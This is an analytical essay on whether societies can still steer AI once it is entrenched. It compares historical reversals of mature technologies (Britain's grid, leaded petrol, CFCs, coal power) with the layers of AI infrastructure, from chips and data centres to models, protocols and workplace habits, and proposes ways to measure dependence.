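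Testing before release will probably reveal some harms from AI better than others. A developer can hire experts to look for ways to misuse a model before releasing it, which is called red-teaming. This could reveal that the model helps with cyberattacks without exposing the public to it. Gans argues that laboratory tests work when the results carry over to ordinary use, as they often do for drugs and building materials. They work less well when people change their behaviour in response to a technology. For example, generative AI may make schoolwork harder to assess and discourage students, but it may also give them new ways to learn. A short test could miss which of these effects eventually outweighs the other.

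Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, assume that small trials are more informative for their size than Gans does. In their model, the probability of learning something useful rises quickly with the first users and more slowly after that:

probability of learning = (trial users ÷ users needed for certainty)^α

where α is between 0 and 1. If certainty requires 100,000 users and α is one half, a trial with 10,000 users succeeds 32 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent if the probability were simply proportional to size. A lower α makes small trials better still. Nobody has a reliable estimate of α for AI, and it surely varies. A few thousand users may be enough to reveal that a chatbot often gives dangerous medical advice, but not that chatbots are slowly changing how a country's voters form opinions.

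Guerreiro and colleagues also show why companies might run trials that are too large or skip them. A company profits from early sales but does not bear all the harm to other people, and it may be more optimistic than the public about the risks. Making it pay for any damage works if the company and the regulator agree about those risks, but an optimistic company expects to pay little and releases the product anyway. A tax based on expected damage would need to account for the company's true beliefs, and the company could lie about them. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore recommend that the regulator either permit release or require a limited trial, and then use the results to approve the product or withdraw it. AI developers have already begun some limited releases of their own.

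Gans suggests two other ways to make late correction easier. One is to prepare for harm, for example by investing in cybersecurity or in support for workers who lose their jobs. This reduces the damage from a mistake, and so also the need for rapid adoption as a way of learning. The other is to fund AI designs the market neglects, so that regulators have an alternative if the dominant design proves harmful. This resembles Croy's advice to keep some corrigible options under development, and has the same drawback, since most of the alternatives will never be needed.

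All three economic models leave out the gradual entrenchment that concerned Hughes and Collingridge. Acemoglu and Lensman give each sector a fixed chance of being unable to switch back, however long it has used the technology. Gans treats adoption as either fully reversible or irreversible, and Guerreiro and colleagues mostly assume it is reversible. If withdrawal cost 15 at first and the cost doubled every two years, it would pass 33 after about two years and four months. Anyone who adopted fully and took longer than that to discover the harm would have done better to wait for a study, if one could have revealed the truth. A small trial avoids most of this problem, but only if it stays small while researchers examine the results.

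## Established systems that were changed after all

Collingridge's advice is more useful to people who are still choosing a technology than to a society that already depends on one. But governments have changed several systems after forty years or more of use, and these cases test the claim that a mature technology can no longer be controlled.

### What happens after momentum

Sovacool and colleagues add three later phases to Hughes's account. In the first, reconfiguration, a system adapts while control over it stays mostly stable. For example, when Dutch ideas about cleanliness changed, sewers replaced cesspools and public authorities took on a different role in dealing with waste.

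In contestation, rivals challenge the organisations in control. South Africa's state electricity monopoly, Eskom, has faced such a challenge since 2008. A programme that began in 2011 bought more than 5,000 megawatts of capacity from 77 independent projects, and the prices bid for new wind and solar power fell by more than half in three years. Eskom responded by delaying the contracts. In 2018 Sovacool and colleagues could not tell whether Eskom would adapt or stagnate.

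The last phase is decline. Around the First World War, nearly all American towns of more than 10,000 people had electric streetcars. The streetcar companies used the law to drive out most of their first motorised rivals, informal taxis called jitneys, but they could not stop buses and private cars. By 1937 half of the American cities with public transport had only buses, and 4 per cent had only streetcars. This is poor evidence that societies can control mature systems, because the change came mostly from passengers and rival companies rather than from deliberate steering.

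Hughes accepted that momentum can break, but thought in 1983 that it took something as massive as a war. Sovacool and colleagues contrast this with the view of another historian, Richard Hirsh, that social movements and new regulation can also break momentum when technology is changing too. In the next four cases, governments redirected mature systems in peacetime, which should hardly ever happen if Hughes was right.

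### Britain's electricity grid

Public electricity supply in Britain began in the early 1880s (University of Guelph, 2024). The House of Lords weakened the 1919 Act, according to IESIS's *Principles for the formulation of policy for the Electricity System*. The 1926 Act gave the industry's regulators, the Electricity Commissioners, the powers they had lacked. It also created a Central Electricity Board to build high-voltage lines between the most efficient power stations and decide how much each should generate.

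Local companies and councils continued to own and run their stations. They sold their electricity to the Board, which sold it wholesale to local distributors, as the Science Museum Group's *Central Electricity Board 1926* explains. Construction started early in 1928, and workers put up the last tower of the main system in September 1933. Grace's Guide's *Central Electricity Board*, which reproduces an account from 1934, says that about 500 stations were supplying the public when the Board began work, and that the Board planned to keep 135 of them. The lines cost about £26.7 million, less than 3 per cent over the estimate. The Board negotiated with more than 21,000 owners and occupiers of land and needed compulsory powers in fewer than 600 cases, according to the Evening Post's *Electrical Britain* (1933).

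Britain also moved to a single frequency, which Japan had decided it could not afford to do. The Clyde Valley, north-east and central England and part of south Wales had non-standard supplies, some at 25 hertz and some at 40. Engineers had to rewind generators and install new motors totalling more than 1.5 million horsepower on customers' premises. By the end of 1932 the Board had permission to borrow £12.7 million for this, nearly half the cost of the grid itself. The change was easier than it would have been in Japan because only certain areas had to convert and the whole industry paid for the work through a levy.

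Connecting the stations saved a lot of money, partly because they could share reserve generators instead of each keeping its own in case of a failure. IESIS reports that spare generating plant fell from 80 per cent to about 15 per cent by 1938, which saved capital equal to three-quarters of the cost of the grid. It also reports that generation costs fell by 24 per cent, though newer stations would probably have brought some of that saving anyway.

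Local distribution changed much less. Britain had 666 electricity undertakings in 1931 and still had about 560 when the government nationalised them in 1948. The reform succeeded partly because it bypassed the local bodies that had defeated earlier plans for London.

### Leaded petrol

The United States first required unleaded petrol to protect catalytic converters, which clean exhaust gases and are destroyed by lead. Many new cars from 1975 would have them, so in January 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered that unleaded petrol be generally available by July 1974. In November it also limited the average lead content of all petrol, this time to protect health. EPA (1973) estimated that these limits would cost up to $75 million, or less than a tenth of a cent per gallon.

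Catalytic converters caused much of the decline in leaded petrol. New cars with converters had fuel inlets that fitted only the nozzles of unleaded pumps, so sales of leaded petrol fell as drivers replaced their old cars. Newell and Rogers (2003) report in *The Market-based Lead Phasedown* that the EPA postponed its limits on refineries until 1979, but that the lead content of American petrol had nevertheless fallen by about 80 per cent by the early 1980s.

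The Reagan administration then considered relaxing the limits. Almost the whole refining industry had wanted this, but several large refiners had already invested in making good petrol with less lead. They realised that strict rules would now help them against smaller competitors. In 1982 the Centers for Disease Control released alarming new evidence about lead and health. The EPA tightened the rules instead, and let refiners that used less lead than the limit sell the difference to those that used more.

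In 1985 the agency announced that it would cut the lead allowed in leaded petrol by a further 90 per cent from the following January (EPA (1985)). It expected this to cost $608 million in 1986 and $441 million in 1992, in 1983 prices, and to bring benefits of more than $5 billion a year from lower blood pressure alone. The 1986 cost is far above the $75 million figure from 1973, but this does not show that delay multiplied the cost, because the 1985 rule removed most of the remaining lead and each further gram was harder to replace than the last.

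Refiners replaced lead mainly by changing their processes, and other additives made up about a third of the shortfall. Under the trading scheme, service stations also found that they could earn lead credits by mixing alcohol into leaded petrol, and 300 of these blenders were reporting trades by the start of 1985. Kettering had told the Surgeon General's conference sixty years earlier that alcohols resisted knocking.

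Leaded petrol made up only 0.6 per cent of American sales in 1995, and a ban on its use in road vehicles took effect on 1 January 1996. The ban exempted aircraft, racing cars, farm equipment and boats. EPA (1996) reported that the level of lead in children's blood had fallen by 70 per cent. Elsewhere the change took much longer. The United Nations Environment Programme's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021) reports that 117 countries still used leaded petrol in 2002 and that Algeria, the last of them, stopped selling it in July 2021.

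### Ozone-destroying chemicals

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, also came from General Motors laboratories, in the 1920s. They were cheap, non-toxic refrigerants, and manufacturers later used them in aerosol sprays and insulating foam and to clean electronics. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs release chlorine high in the atmosphere, where it breaks down the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation. The reaction does not use up the chlorine, so one atom can destroy many ozone molecules.

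*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes the response of DuPont, which had more than half of American capacity for making CFCs and nearly a quarter of the world's. The company argued for delay until the science was clearer. But in 1975 Johnson Wax and other makers of consumer goods began to abandon CFC aerosols, and the government then phased out most of the rest. By the mid-1980s, however, growing use of CFCs in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than made up for the loss of aerosols.

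In 1980 DuPont helped organise an alliance of producers and users to oppose further regulation. Official estimates of ozone damage then fell, new rules looked unlikely, and DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, which nobody had predicted. The next year DuPont's own scientists calculated that growing production would seriously deplete ozone, and in September 1986 the company endorsed international limits.

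Producers also had commercial reasons to replace CFCs. CFCs had become barely profitable, and DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much and face less competition. Customers would not pay that price while they could still buy CFCs, so only governments could create the market. Most users could afford the higher price, because the refrigerant is a small part of the cost of a refrigerator. The EPA projected that the treaty and the resulting shortages would bring the five American producers about $7 billion in profits, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Industry scrambles to find ozone-safe CFC substitutes*.

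That treaty, the Montreal Protocol of 1987, at first required countries only to halve CFC production by 2000. In March 1988 DuPont's chairman refused a request from three senators to stop making CFCs. NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest* records that a scientific panel then reported ozone losses of 1.7 to 3 per cent over the Northern Hemisphere. Three weeks after the refusal, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs as substitutes became available. Company officials thought alternatives for the main uses were at least five years away, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*.

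Falkner (2005) calls the 1987 Montreal Protocol a partial and in many ways unsatisfactory solution. Governments later strengthened it as the industries that used CFCs found ways to do without them. By UNEP's count, production of the controlled substances fell 98 per cent, from more than 1.8 million tonnes in 1987 to about 45,000 tonnes by the end of 2010.

### Coal power in Britain

Britain's last coal-fired power station, Ratcliffe-on-Soar, closed in September 2024, nine years after the government said it intended to end coal power by 2025. The whole change took longer than those nine years, which would have been quick for a technology that had supplied the public since the 1880s.

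Sovacool and colleagues trace the decline of British coal through several decades and several unrelated causes. The London smog of 1952 killed thousands of people and led to the Clean Air Acts, and smokeless zones pushed households towards other fuels. The Thatcher government, elected in 1979, regarded the coal industry as a monopoly that obstructed the market. After ministers privatised electricity supply in the 1990s, generating companies turned to gas, which displaced 50 million tons of coal production. British mines produced 44 million tons in 1995 and 9 million in 2015. (Power stations also burned imported coal, so these figures exaggerate how far coal power itself had shrunk.)

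Few of the people behind these events were trying to end coal power, and most acted before climate change became a leading reason to do so. The 2015 decision finished a process that was already well advanced. The cost of ending coal power is impossible to isolate, because much of the money went on gas, nuclear and wind power that the country would have needed in some form as its old stations wore out. The change also hurt miners, as employment in the industry fell to about 10,000.

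### What made late change possible

| | Electricity supply | Leaded petrol (US) | Ozone-destroying chemicals | Coal power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age when government decided | About 45 years | 50 years | About 60 years | Over 130 years |
| Trigger | High costs and a government inquiry | Catalytic converters, then health evidence | Discovery of the ozone hole | Cheap gas, then climate policy |
| Substitute | High-voltage lines, already in use | Other ways to prevent knock, at higher cost | Known, but years from sale | Gas, nuclear and wind power |
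| Producers | About 500 power stations | Four additive makers, about 250 refineries | Five in the US | A few generating companies |
| From decision to result | 7 years (1926–33) | 23 years (1973–96) | 23 years (1987–2010) | 9 years (2015–24) |
| Cost | £26.7 million, plus at least £12.7 million for frequency | Up to $608 million a year for the 1985 rule | Substitutes at 5 to 10 times the price | No separate total |

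None of the four decisions needed a war. The First World War strengthened the case for a British grid, but Parliament did not act until eight years after it ended. A shock can also make such a decision harder. The Arab oil embargo began the month before the EPA limited lead in 1973, and the agency had to explain that its rules would raise the country's use of crude oil by only 0.4 per cent.

It helped that CFCs had few producers, because one company's change of mind altered the politics of the whole industry. But systems with many participants changed too. The British grid brought in hundreds of local undertakings, and trading made the lead limits tolerable for hundreds of refineries. Change also did not require a substitute to be on sale already. DuPont abandoned its research on CFC substitutes when regulation looked unlikely and resumed it when regulation looked certain. A government that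 waits for a substitute before regulating may therefore wait indefinitely, if companies will not develop one until they expect regulation.

All four changes left most of the surrounding system as it was. Drivers bought unleaded petrol at the same filling stations, households that stopped using coal-fired electricity kept their lamps, and refrigerator owners could keep their appliances until they wore out. This avoided several sources of rigidity, since few people had to learn new skills or write off equipment early. Where customers needed new motors, as in Britain, the whole industry shared the cost.

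Part of the industry also stood to gain from limits on CFCs. Maxwell and Briscoe call alliances between environmentalists and companies that stand to profit coalitions of "the green and the greedy". DuPont came to support the CFC limits, even though it was also a leading maker of the lead additive, and the additive makers had fought the lead limits to the end. The most likely explanation is that DuPont could expect to sell the replacement for CFCs, whereas refiners could replace lead largely by changing their own refining processes.

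Finally, someone had the power to impose the change. British reformers had lacked that power in 1919, as had American federal officials in 1925. By 1973 the Clean Air Act allowed the EPA to limit lead in petrol.

### The car as a contrast

Removing lead from petrol did not reduce dependence on the car. In its 2021 announcement, UNEP said it expected 1.2 billion new vehicles in the coming decades, and transport's share of energy-related greenhouse gas emissions to rise from nearly a quarter to a third by 2050. France tried to win passengers back to rail with high-speed trains, but cars and roads improved as well. Between the 1920s and the 1970s, road's share of French land freight had risen from about 10 per cent to more than 50, while rail's had fallen from over 70 per cent to under 40.

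The car lacks most of what made the other changes possible. No single product can replace it, because people have chosen homes, jobs and schools on the assumption that they can drive between them. Switching to electric cars removes the exhaust but keeps the roads, the parking and the distances, so it only changes a component, as unleaded petrol did, though a much bigger one. Replacing the car would also require nearly every household that owns one to change its habits, whereas hardly anyone needed to notice the end of CFCs.

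Changing a component may even help the larger system survive. Sovacool and colleagues cite Iskender Gökalp's argument that managers under pressure sometimes adopt features of a rival technology and so prolong the old system's life. More people would have opposed cars if they had still poisoned children and filled cities with smog. Whether removing lead counts as a success or a diversion depends on the aim, since it greatly improved public health but made little difference to how people travel.

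### How much the successes prove

Historians write about these reversals because they succeeded, so the cases don't show how often such attempts succeed. If governments had tried to change a hundred mature systems and managed it in four, the same four would still be famous. A fair test would list the systems that people were trying to change in a given year, such as 1970, and count how many they have changed since. Sovacool and colleagues conclude that fully established systems rarely decline completely.

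Government action may also get credit for changes that were coming anyway. Newell and Rogers report that the limits on refineries accounted for about 36 per cent of the fall in lead between 1979 and 1988. The rest came from the replacement of old cars, which would eventually have ended most use of lead. The limits brought the reduction forward by about six years. But some of the credit for the remaining 64 per cent also belongs to government, because its exhaust rules had put converters in the new cars.

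American leaded petrol took 23 years to disappear from the roads counting from 1973, but 71 years counting from the 1925 conference at which Hamilton and Henderson warned against it. The second figure better reflects the harm caused by late control. Lead can cause permanent nerve damage, so the 1996 ban came too late for many people who grew up before it. UNEP cites studies suggesting that leaded petrol reduced children's IQ by 5 to 10 points.

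The ozone layer can recover, but slowly. The Antarctic hole of 2026 was the largest in a decade, at 10.5 million square miles on 18 September, according to ABC News' *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026). NOAA (2026), the American atmospheric agency, attributed the greater loss to the weather and said long-term recovery was still on track. By then, governments had been limiting ozone-depleting chemicals for almost forty years. These late controls stopped the damage from growing, but earlier ones would have achieved more.

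### Whether mature systems are deterministic

Sovacool and colleagues write that large systems exert a "soft determinism" on the people who live with them, but that resistance to change is neither inevitable nor fully deterministic. The four reversals refute determinism if it means that a mature system has only one possible future. Parliament could have left British electricity as it was for another decade, as it had after 1919, and DuPont could have kept fighting.

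The evidence better supports the weaker claim that an established system strongly influences how much different changes cost and who must agree to them. In 1926 Britain could afford a national grid but could not politically abolish several hundred local electricity undertakings, so it built the grid and kept the undertakings for another 22 years. In the 1970s American officials could change what went into a petrol tank far more easily than where people lived and worked.

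Sovacool and colleagues add that a system's continuity takes constant effort by those who benefit from it. In 1980 DuPont helped found an alliance to resist regulation of CFCs, and six years later the alliance announced its support for limits on them. The factories and refrigerators were much the same in both years, but the evidence and the companies' expected earnings had changed. "Deterministic" is a poor word for this kind of resistance, because it attributes the owners' choice to the technology. The word is more accurate for the car, where resistance does not depend on a few companies and no single change of mind could end it.

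## How settled AI is, layer by layer

A few companies build the leading AI models and pay for most of the data centres, so a change of mind at one of them could matter as much as DuPont's did for CFCs. But people are also beginning to organise their work around AI, as they did around the car, and no company could undo that by itself. Some layers of the stack are therefore much more settled than others, and within a layer some parts age faster than the rest.

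| Part of AI | Replacement time | Money or people committed | Who can change it | How settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 3 to 9 years, depending on the measure | Part of over $3 trillion in future spending | Chip makers and cloud companies | Open again at each replacement |
| Data centres | 15 to 30 years for many leases | Over $1 trillion in leases not yet begun | Owners, tenants, local governments | Settling fast |
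| Power plants | Decades | 52 gigawatts of US gas plants under construction | Utilities, lenders, regulators | Open on paper, settled once built |
| Single models | Months | Perhaps $1 billion to train one by 2027 | Their developers | Unsettled |
| The method behind them | No successor in sight | Every leading developer | No single organisation | Settled for now |
| Products and protocols | Months for a product, longer for a protocol | No reliable total | Vendors and their large customers | Products open, protocols settling |
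| Organisations and habits | Years | A quarter of US businesses | Employers, workers, governments | Mostly early |

### Buildings that will outlast their chips

By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, according to Stanciuc's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (2026). Leases that had not yet begun made up $1.3 trillion, and some run for 30 years. The rest was for other orders, including equipment and energy. The total is approximate because each company reports differently and some of the money is not for data centres. Alphabet alone had committed over $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier. In a separate count, Morgan Stanley found about $3 trillion in commitments that seven companies had not yet put on their balance sheets, according to Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending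 is bigger than you think* (2026). The two counts overlap, so they should not be added together.

The companies have not paid most of this money yet, but a signed lease has much the same effect as sunk investment. A tenant that leaves still owes the rent, so it saves little by leaving. Reuters' *AI data-centre race builds $1 trillion lease burden for Big Tech* (2026) points out that the companies could be paying for capacity that is "difficult to shed". Oracle looks the most exposed. Its $260 billion of future leases generally run for 15 to 19 years, and it has warned that they may not match its customers' contracts. If a customer left after five years, Oracle would have to fill the space for another decade or more. BASF had a similar problem with its surplus ammonia plants.

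Long debts are weaker evidence of lock-in than long leases, because a bond commits a company to repay money, not to keep running AI. A fund manager quoted in Fortune (2026) says investors are comfortable with 30- and 40-year debt, and in some cases 100-year debt. At the end of 2025, Alphabet had $126.8 billion in cash, more than enough to cover its $46.5 billion of long-term debt.

The chips inside the buildings have much shorter lives. Chris Brightman, who runs the investment firm Research Affiliates, estimates that AI hardware loses its economic value in about three years (Tully, 2026, *The hidden menace behind Big Tech's AI arms race*). By Brightman's figures, an Nvidia H100 chip makes a profit of $36,000 in its second year and loses more than $4,400 in its fourth, because newer chips do far more computing with the same electricity. Steel mills and railway tracks, by comparison, lost their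 value over 40 to 45 years. The large technology companies spread the cost of their chips over five or six years, and Amazon's Andy Jassy says the chips remain useful for that long. In 2025, though, Amazon shortened its estimate for some servers while Meta lengthened its own, according to the National Law Review.

The chips physically last longer than any of these estimates. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, found that Google and Microsoft retired several older types from their cloud services seven to nine years after launch, and never because the chips had stopped working. In two groups of newer chips at an American research centre, fewer than 1 per cent a year needed physical replacement. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, explains that a working chip can still be obsolete because a competitor may be able to buy the same amount of computing for much less.

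The useful figure for steering is how quickly new chips replace old ones. If companies keep chips for six years, they replace about a sixth of them each year, and if they keep them for three years, about a third. A building on a 30-year lease would house five to ten generations of chips. A government that wanted AI chips to have a new security feature could therefore reach most of them within a few years by regulating only new sales, much as American exhaust rules spread unleaded petrol as drivers replaced their cars. Replacing chips will not move a data centre out of a town that is short of water. But Rajgopal points out that new chips may need new buildings, power supplies and cooling, so a tenant's building could be out of date long before the lease ends.

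Power plants also last for decades, but most of those planned for AI have not been built. By the middle of 2026, American developers had plans for 378 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity, including 189 gigawatts to supply data centres on site, according to Axios' *A stunning U.S. gas build-out is coming — maybe* (2026). Only 52 gigawatts, about a seventh, were under construction. HumanProgress cites an estimate that about 30 per cent of proposed gas projects have historically begun operating. At that rate, about 113 gigawatts would come into operation. Global Energy Monitor reports that nearly a quarter of the gas projects meant for data centres have no start year.

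Other figures suggest that the plans are firmer than this. *An Inflection Point for the U.S. Power Sector* (Taylor and Reolfi, 2026) reports that in 2025 developers cancelled only 2.9 per cent of the 51.6 gigawatts of planned fossil-fuel capacity listed in federal records at the start of the year. The two estimates probably describe different groups of projects, because a developer can announce a plant long before it files detailed plans with the government. One year of cancellations also understates how many projects will eventually fail.

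Outsiders have most influence over a data centre before construction begins. Lenders can refuse money, turbine makers may have none to sell, and voters can object. *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments* (Wilden, 2026) reports an estimate by the energy analytics firm Orennia that the US midterm elections of November 2026 created new risks for 191 gigawatts of planned data-centre capacity, with the greatest exposure in Texas, Ohio and Georgia. That capacity may still be built, but no election could do as much to data centres that are already running.

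Global Energy Monitor also warns that new gas plants could lock in emissions and could lose their value if the expected demand from AI does not appear. These risks are different, because a plant that closes for lack of customers wastes its owner's money but emits nothing. If the owner found other customers instead, the plant would lock in emissions. Finding them would be easier for a plant with a grid connection than for one that supplies a single data centre.

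### Models and the method behind them

A developer can replace a model without changing the data center that runs it. In November 2026 Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 set a record on an index that combines many tests of AI ability. About a week later OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it, according to Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). Most frontier models lead for months at best, and many customers switch to the next version by choosing it from a menu.

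Developers can also change the rules for a model's behaviour. OpenAI publishes its rules in a document called the Model Spec. In October 2026 it reorganised them around five values, including honesty and human agency, and dropped much of the detailed guidance on style, as *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains. Few car makers or power companies could revise the basic rules of their product so easily. But revised rules change nothing until training makes models follow them, and training does not always work as the developer intends. Developers also cannot recall copies of a model that the public has downloaded.

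Few organisations can make these changes, and the number may shrink. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) cites an estimate that the cost of training a frontier model has multiplied by about 2.4 each year since 2016 and will pass $1 billion by 2027 if this continues. A handful of companies can therefore change the model layer easily, but everyone else can hardly change it except through those companies, their customers or the law.

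The method is more settled than any single model. All the leading models are large neural networks, webs of simple calculations that developers train on huge amounts of data. Nvidia and its competitors design chips specifically for these calculations, most AI researchers have learned to work with these networks, and the $3 trillion in commitments rests on the assumption that demand for them will keep growing. In Hughes's terms, the method has accumulated special-purpose machines, skills and organisations, even though each model lasts only a short time. Similarly, a typical car wears out long before the road system built for it.

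Replacing a model does not fix problems that come from the method used to build it. A developer can retrain a model that gives bad medical advice. But nobody can fully explain how a large neural network reaches its answers, and the next model will be another large neural network. Anyone who thinks AI will be safe only if people can inspect its reasoning line by line may want a different method, and changing the method would be much harder than replacing a model.

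It is less clear that the method persists because of momentum. Neural networks have kept improving, which is enough to explain why people still use them. *Grounded Scaling* (Ding and Wang, 2026) lists replacing or extending the present approach as one of four routes to more capable AI. But several of its examples are new kinds of neural network, or ways of letting a network search for longer before it answers, so they could use much of the same hardware. It would be good evidence of momentum if a promising method needed different chips and investors ignored it because their money was already in data centres full of the old ones.

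### The cost of changing supplier

Products, and the protocols that connect them, sit between the model and its users. A protocol is a shared set of rules that lets programs exchange information. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (2024) gives models a standard way to reach files, databases and other tools, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol (2025) lets agents from different companies work together. Ding and Wang write that such standards have moved from research to deployment.

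A common protocol, like a lamp socket, makes the things it connects easier to replace. A company that connects its records to a model through an open protocol can try another supplier's model without rebuilding the connection. But the protocol itself becomes harder to replace as more products rely on it. If it turned out to have a serious security weakness, thousands of companies might have to change their software at about the same time. Japan's utilities agreed on a transmission voltage when there were hardly any high-voltage lines to replace, and AI protocols are probably near the end of a similar period.

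A shared protocol does not make switching free, because models behave differently even when they receive the same instructions. Ding and Wang give a formula that helps to show why small differences matter. If each step of a task succeeds with probability δ, and the steps are independent, then

chance of completing *k* steps = δ^*k*

Small error rates compound over the steps of a task, whether the errors come from the websites and databases an agent uses or from a change of model. Suppose a company has tuned an agent until it gets each step of a 20-step task right 99 per cent of the time. It then completes 82 per cent of tasks without a mistake. If a rival model manages 97 per cent per step before anyone has adjusted it to the company's systems, it completes only 54 per cent. The rival model may be just as good after a few weeks of testing, but the company has to pay for that testing for every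 such task it has automated.

Companies that rent out computing may be more tied down than their customers. Oracle's warning about its leases implies that some customers can leave years before Oracle can get out of those leases. Fees for moving data out of a cloud service have long discouraged customers from changing provider, but governments can ban them. From January 2027, the European Union's Data Act, as adopted in 2023, bans providers from charging customers for switching, though customers would still have to pay for retesting their AI agents.

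AI may also reduce the cost of leaving AI suppliers. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (Schieferdecker, 2026) describes agents that can plan, write, test and revise software over many steps. Companies could use such agents to adapt their systems to a rival supplier's model, work that was once among the main expenses of changing software. Schieferdecker still expects new dependence to arise, because whoever controls the AI that produces software will increasingly control the software. A company might be able to switch cheaply between suppliers' agents but have too few programmers left to maintain its software without any agents.

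### Organisations and habits

AI has reached many workplaces, but most employees don't use it every day. A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), though the share is above 60 per cent among computing and publishing firms. In *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026), Gallup found that 53 per cent of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, and 16 per cent, or about three in ten of those users, used it every day.

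The effect on profits is smaller still. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, from August, found that 37 per cent of companies reported any effect on operating profit, and that this share was not growing. These surveys cover different groups and cannot be combined into a single measure, but together they suggest that AI use has spread faster than dependence on it.

The profit figure is a poor measure of dependence, however. A company can depend on a technology that earns it nothing extra. Once all its competitors have e-mail, for example, a firm gains no advantage from it but would suffer badly without it. An AI tool can also raise a company's profits this year and be easy to drop the next.

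Employers decide how to divide the work, employees form their own habits, and governments set rules for both, so nobody can change this layer with one decision. That also makes it hard to settle quickly. Most organisations probably still have people who remember how to do the work without AI, because many were doing it that way two or three years ago.

### Normal technology or lock-in under way

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change society over decades. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption, which they think is limited by how fast people, organisations and laws can change. Electricity is one of their examples. Factory owners who merely replaced steam engines with electric motors gained little, and the large gains came some forty years later,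 after owners had redesigned their factories and the way people worked in them.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to spread especially slowly where mistakes are dangerous. They cite a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. They think there is time to observe AI in use and adjust. The surveys fit this reasonably well. Models have become far more capable since the essay appeared, yet most companies still report no effect on profit.

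But slow diffusion does not guarantee a long window for steering, because the first large purchases settle some features of a technology, and millions of later users inherit them. Japan's two electrical frequencies, for example, date from a time when very few Japanese had electricity. In AI's hardware layer, companies have already signed leases for data centres well ahead of proven demand.

Several authors think lock-in is already under way. Herrera (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, argues that governments should correct AI's course before finance, data centres and working routines become too closely connected. Schön and colleagues, writing for the German Informatics Society, want regulators to treat AI as infrastructure because they expect its integration into other systems to cause harm that may be irreversible. Both works give good reasons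 to expect lock-in, but neither measures it or tests how hard it would be for an organisation to give AI up. Herrera describes the framework's propositions as conceptual and not yet validated by evidence, while Schön and colleagues rely on a literature review and use six interviews only as illustrations.

The two sides disagree less than they appear to, because the work that makes AI slow to spread also makes it hard to remove. Ding and Wang, who work for the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba, give the example of a purchasing agent, which has to find suppliers, compare prices, ask about custom orders, negotiate, pay and check delivery. If each of these six steps works 90 per cent of the time, the agent completes only 53 per cent of its purchases. Ding and Wang conclude that redesigning online systems for agents would be better than waiting for agents that can cope with any system. This redesign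 would take years, as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict. Afterwards, people might find the redesigned systems awkward to use, which would give companies a reason to keep the agents.

The factory owners who gained most from electricity had rebuilt their factories around it, and they could not easily have returned to steam. An organisation that only gives its staff a chatbot is like a factory that just replaced its steam engine with an electric motor. It has gained little so far, but it can still change course fairly easily. If this comparison holds, the figures that show AI's economic effects growing slowly are also evidence that much of the institutional layer can still be changed. A jump in the share of companies reporting higher profits might then be an early sign that the window for steering AI is closing.

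### Use and entrenchment

A technology's entrenchment depends on what else would have to change if people stopped using it, rather than on how many people use it or how often. Herrera says that AI becomes infrastructure when others organise their practices around it, people need access to it to take part in something, and they cannot replace it without serious disruption. A technology can have a huge number of users and meet none of these conditions.

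The number of users can be a poor measure of how entrenched AI is. Suppose that 1,000 employees of one company use a chatbot every day to draft e-mails. Without it, the e-mails would take longer to write. An insurer with only 20 employees who work with AI would be much more entrenched if its system settled 5,000 claims a day and it had kept only ten claims assessors. At 15 minutes per claim, settling them all by hand would take about 156 full-time assessors. The ten could settle only 320 a day, so the backlog would grow by 4,680 claims a day.

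The insurer's dependence on AI is also different from its dependence on any one supplier. If it could switch to another company's model within a week, no single supplier would have much power over it, but it still could not do without AI. Competition and open protocols reduce the dependence on suppliers, but they may deepen the dependence on AI, because a manager who knows that replacement models are easy to find will worry less about dismissing the last claims assessors.

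Surveys of adoption would be more useful if they also asked:

- how much of its normal work an organisation could do if its AI systems stopped for a day, a week or a month
- how long it took to change supplier, and what it cost, when the organisation last tried
- how many other systems and outside organisations rely on the AI system's output
- how many employees can still do the work without AI, and when they last did so
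- how long its contracts run, and what it would pay to end them early.

Many companies do not know the answers, and those that do may not want to publish them. A regulator could start by asking hospitals, banks and power companies, which already have to plan for equipment failures, to rehearse working without AI. A rehearsal provides better evidence than a questionnaire, because managers may not realise how much depends on a system until someone switches it off.

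The questions would need repeating every year, because the case for acting early depends on how quickly change is getting harder. If the insurer needed one month to restore its manual service this year and three months next year, it would be rapidly losing its freedom to reverse course, even if it still had only 20 employees working with AI.

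## Whether deep integration of AI closes the window

An insurer that has dismissed nearly all its claims assessors cannot quickly stop using AI. But it may still be able to change supplier within weeks, or have a person review every large claim the system rejects. Whether deep integration ends the chance to shape AI therefore depends partly on which change people want to make.

### The argument from integration

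The claim that integration closes the window for steering rests on three premises:

1. Organisations that build AI deeply into their work come to depend on it.
2. The more they depend on it, the more it costs them to withdraw it.
3. Once withdrawal costs enough, nobody can in practice change AI's course.

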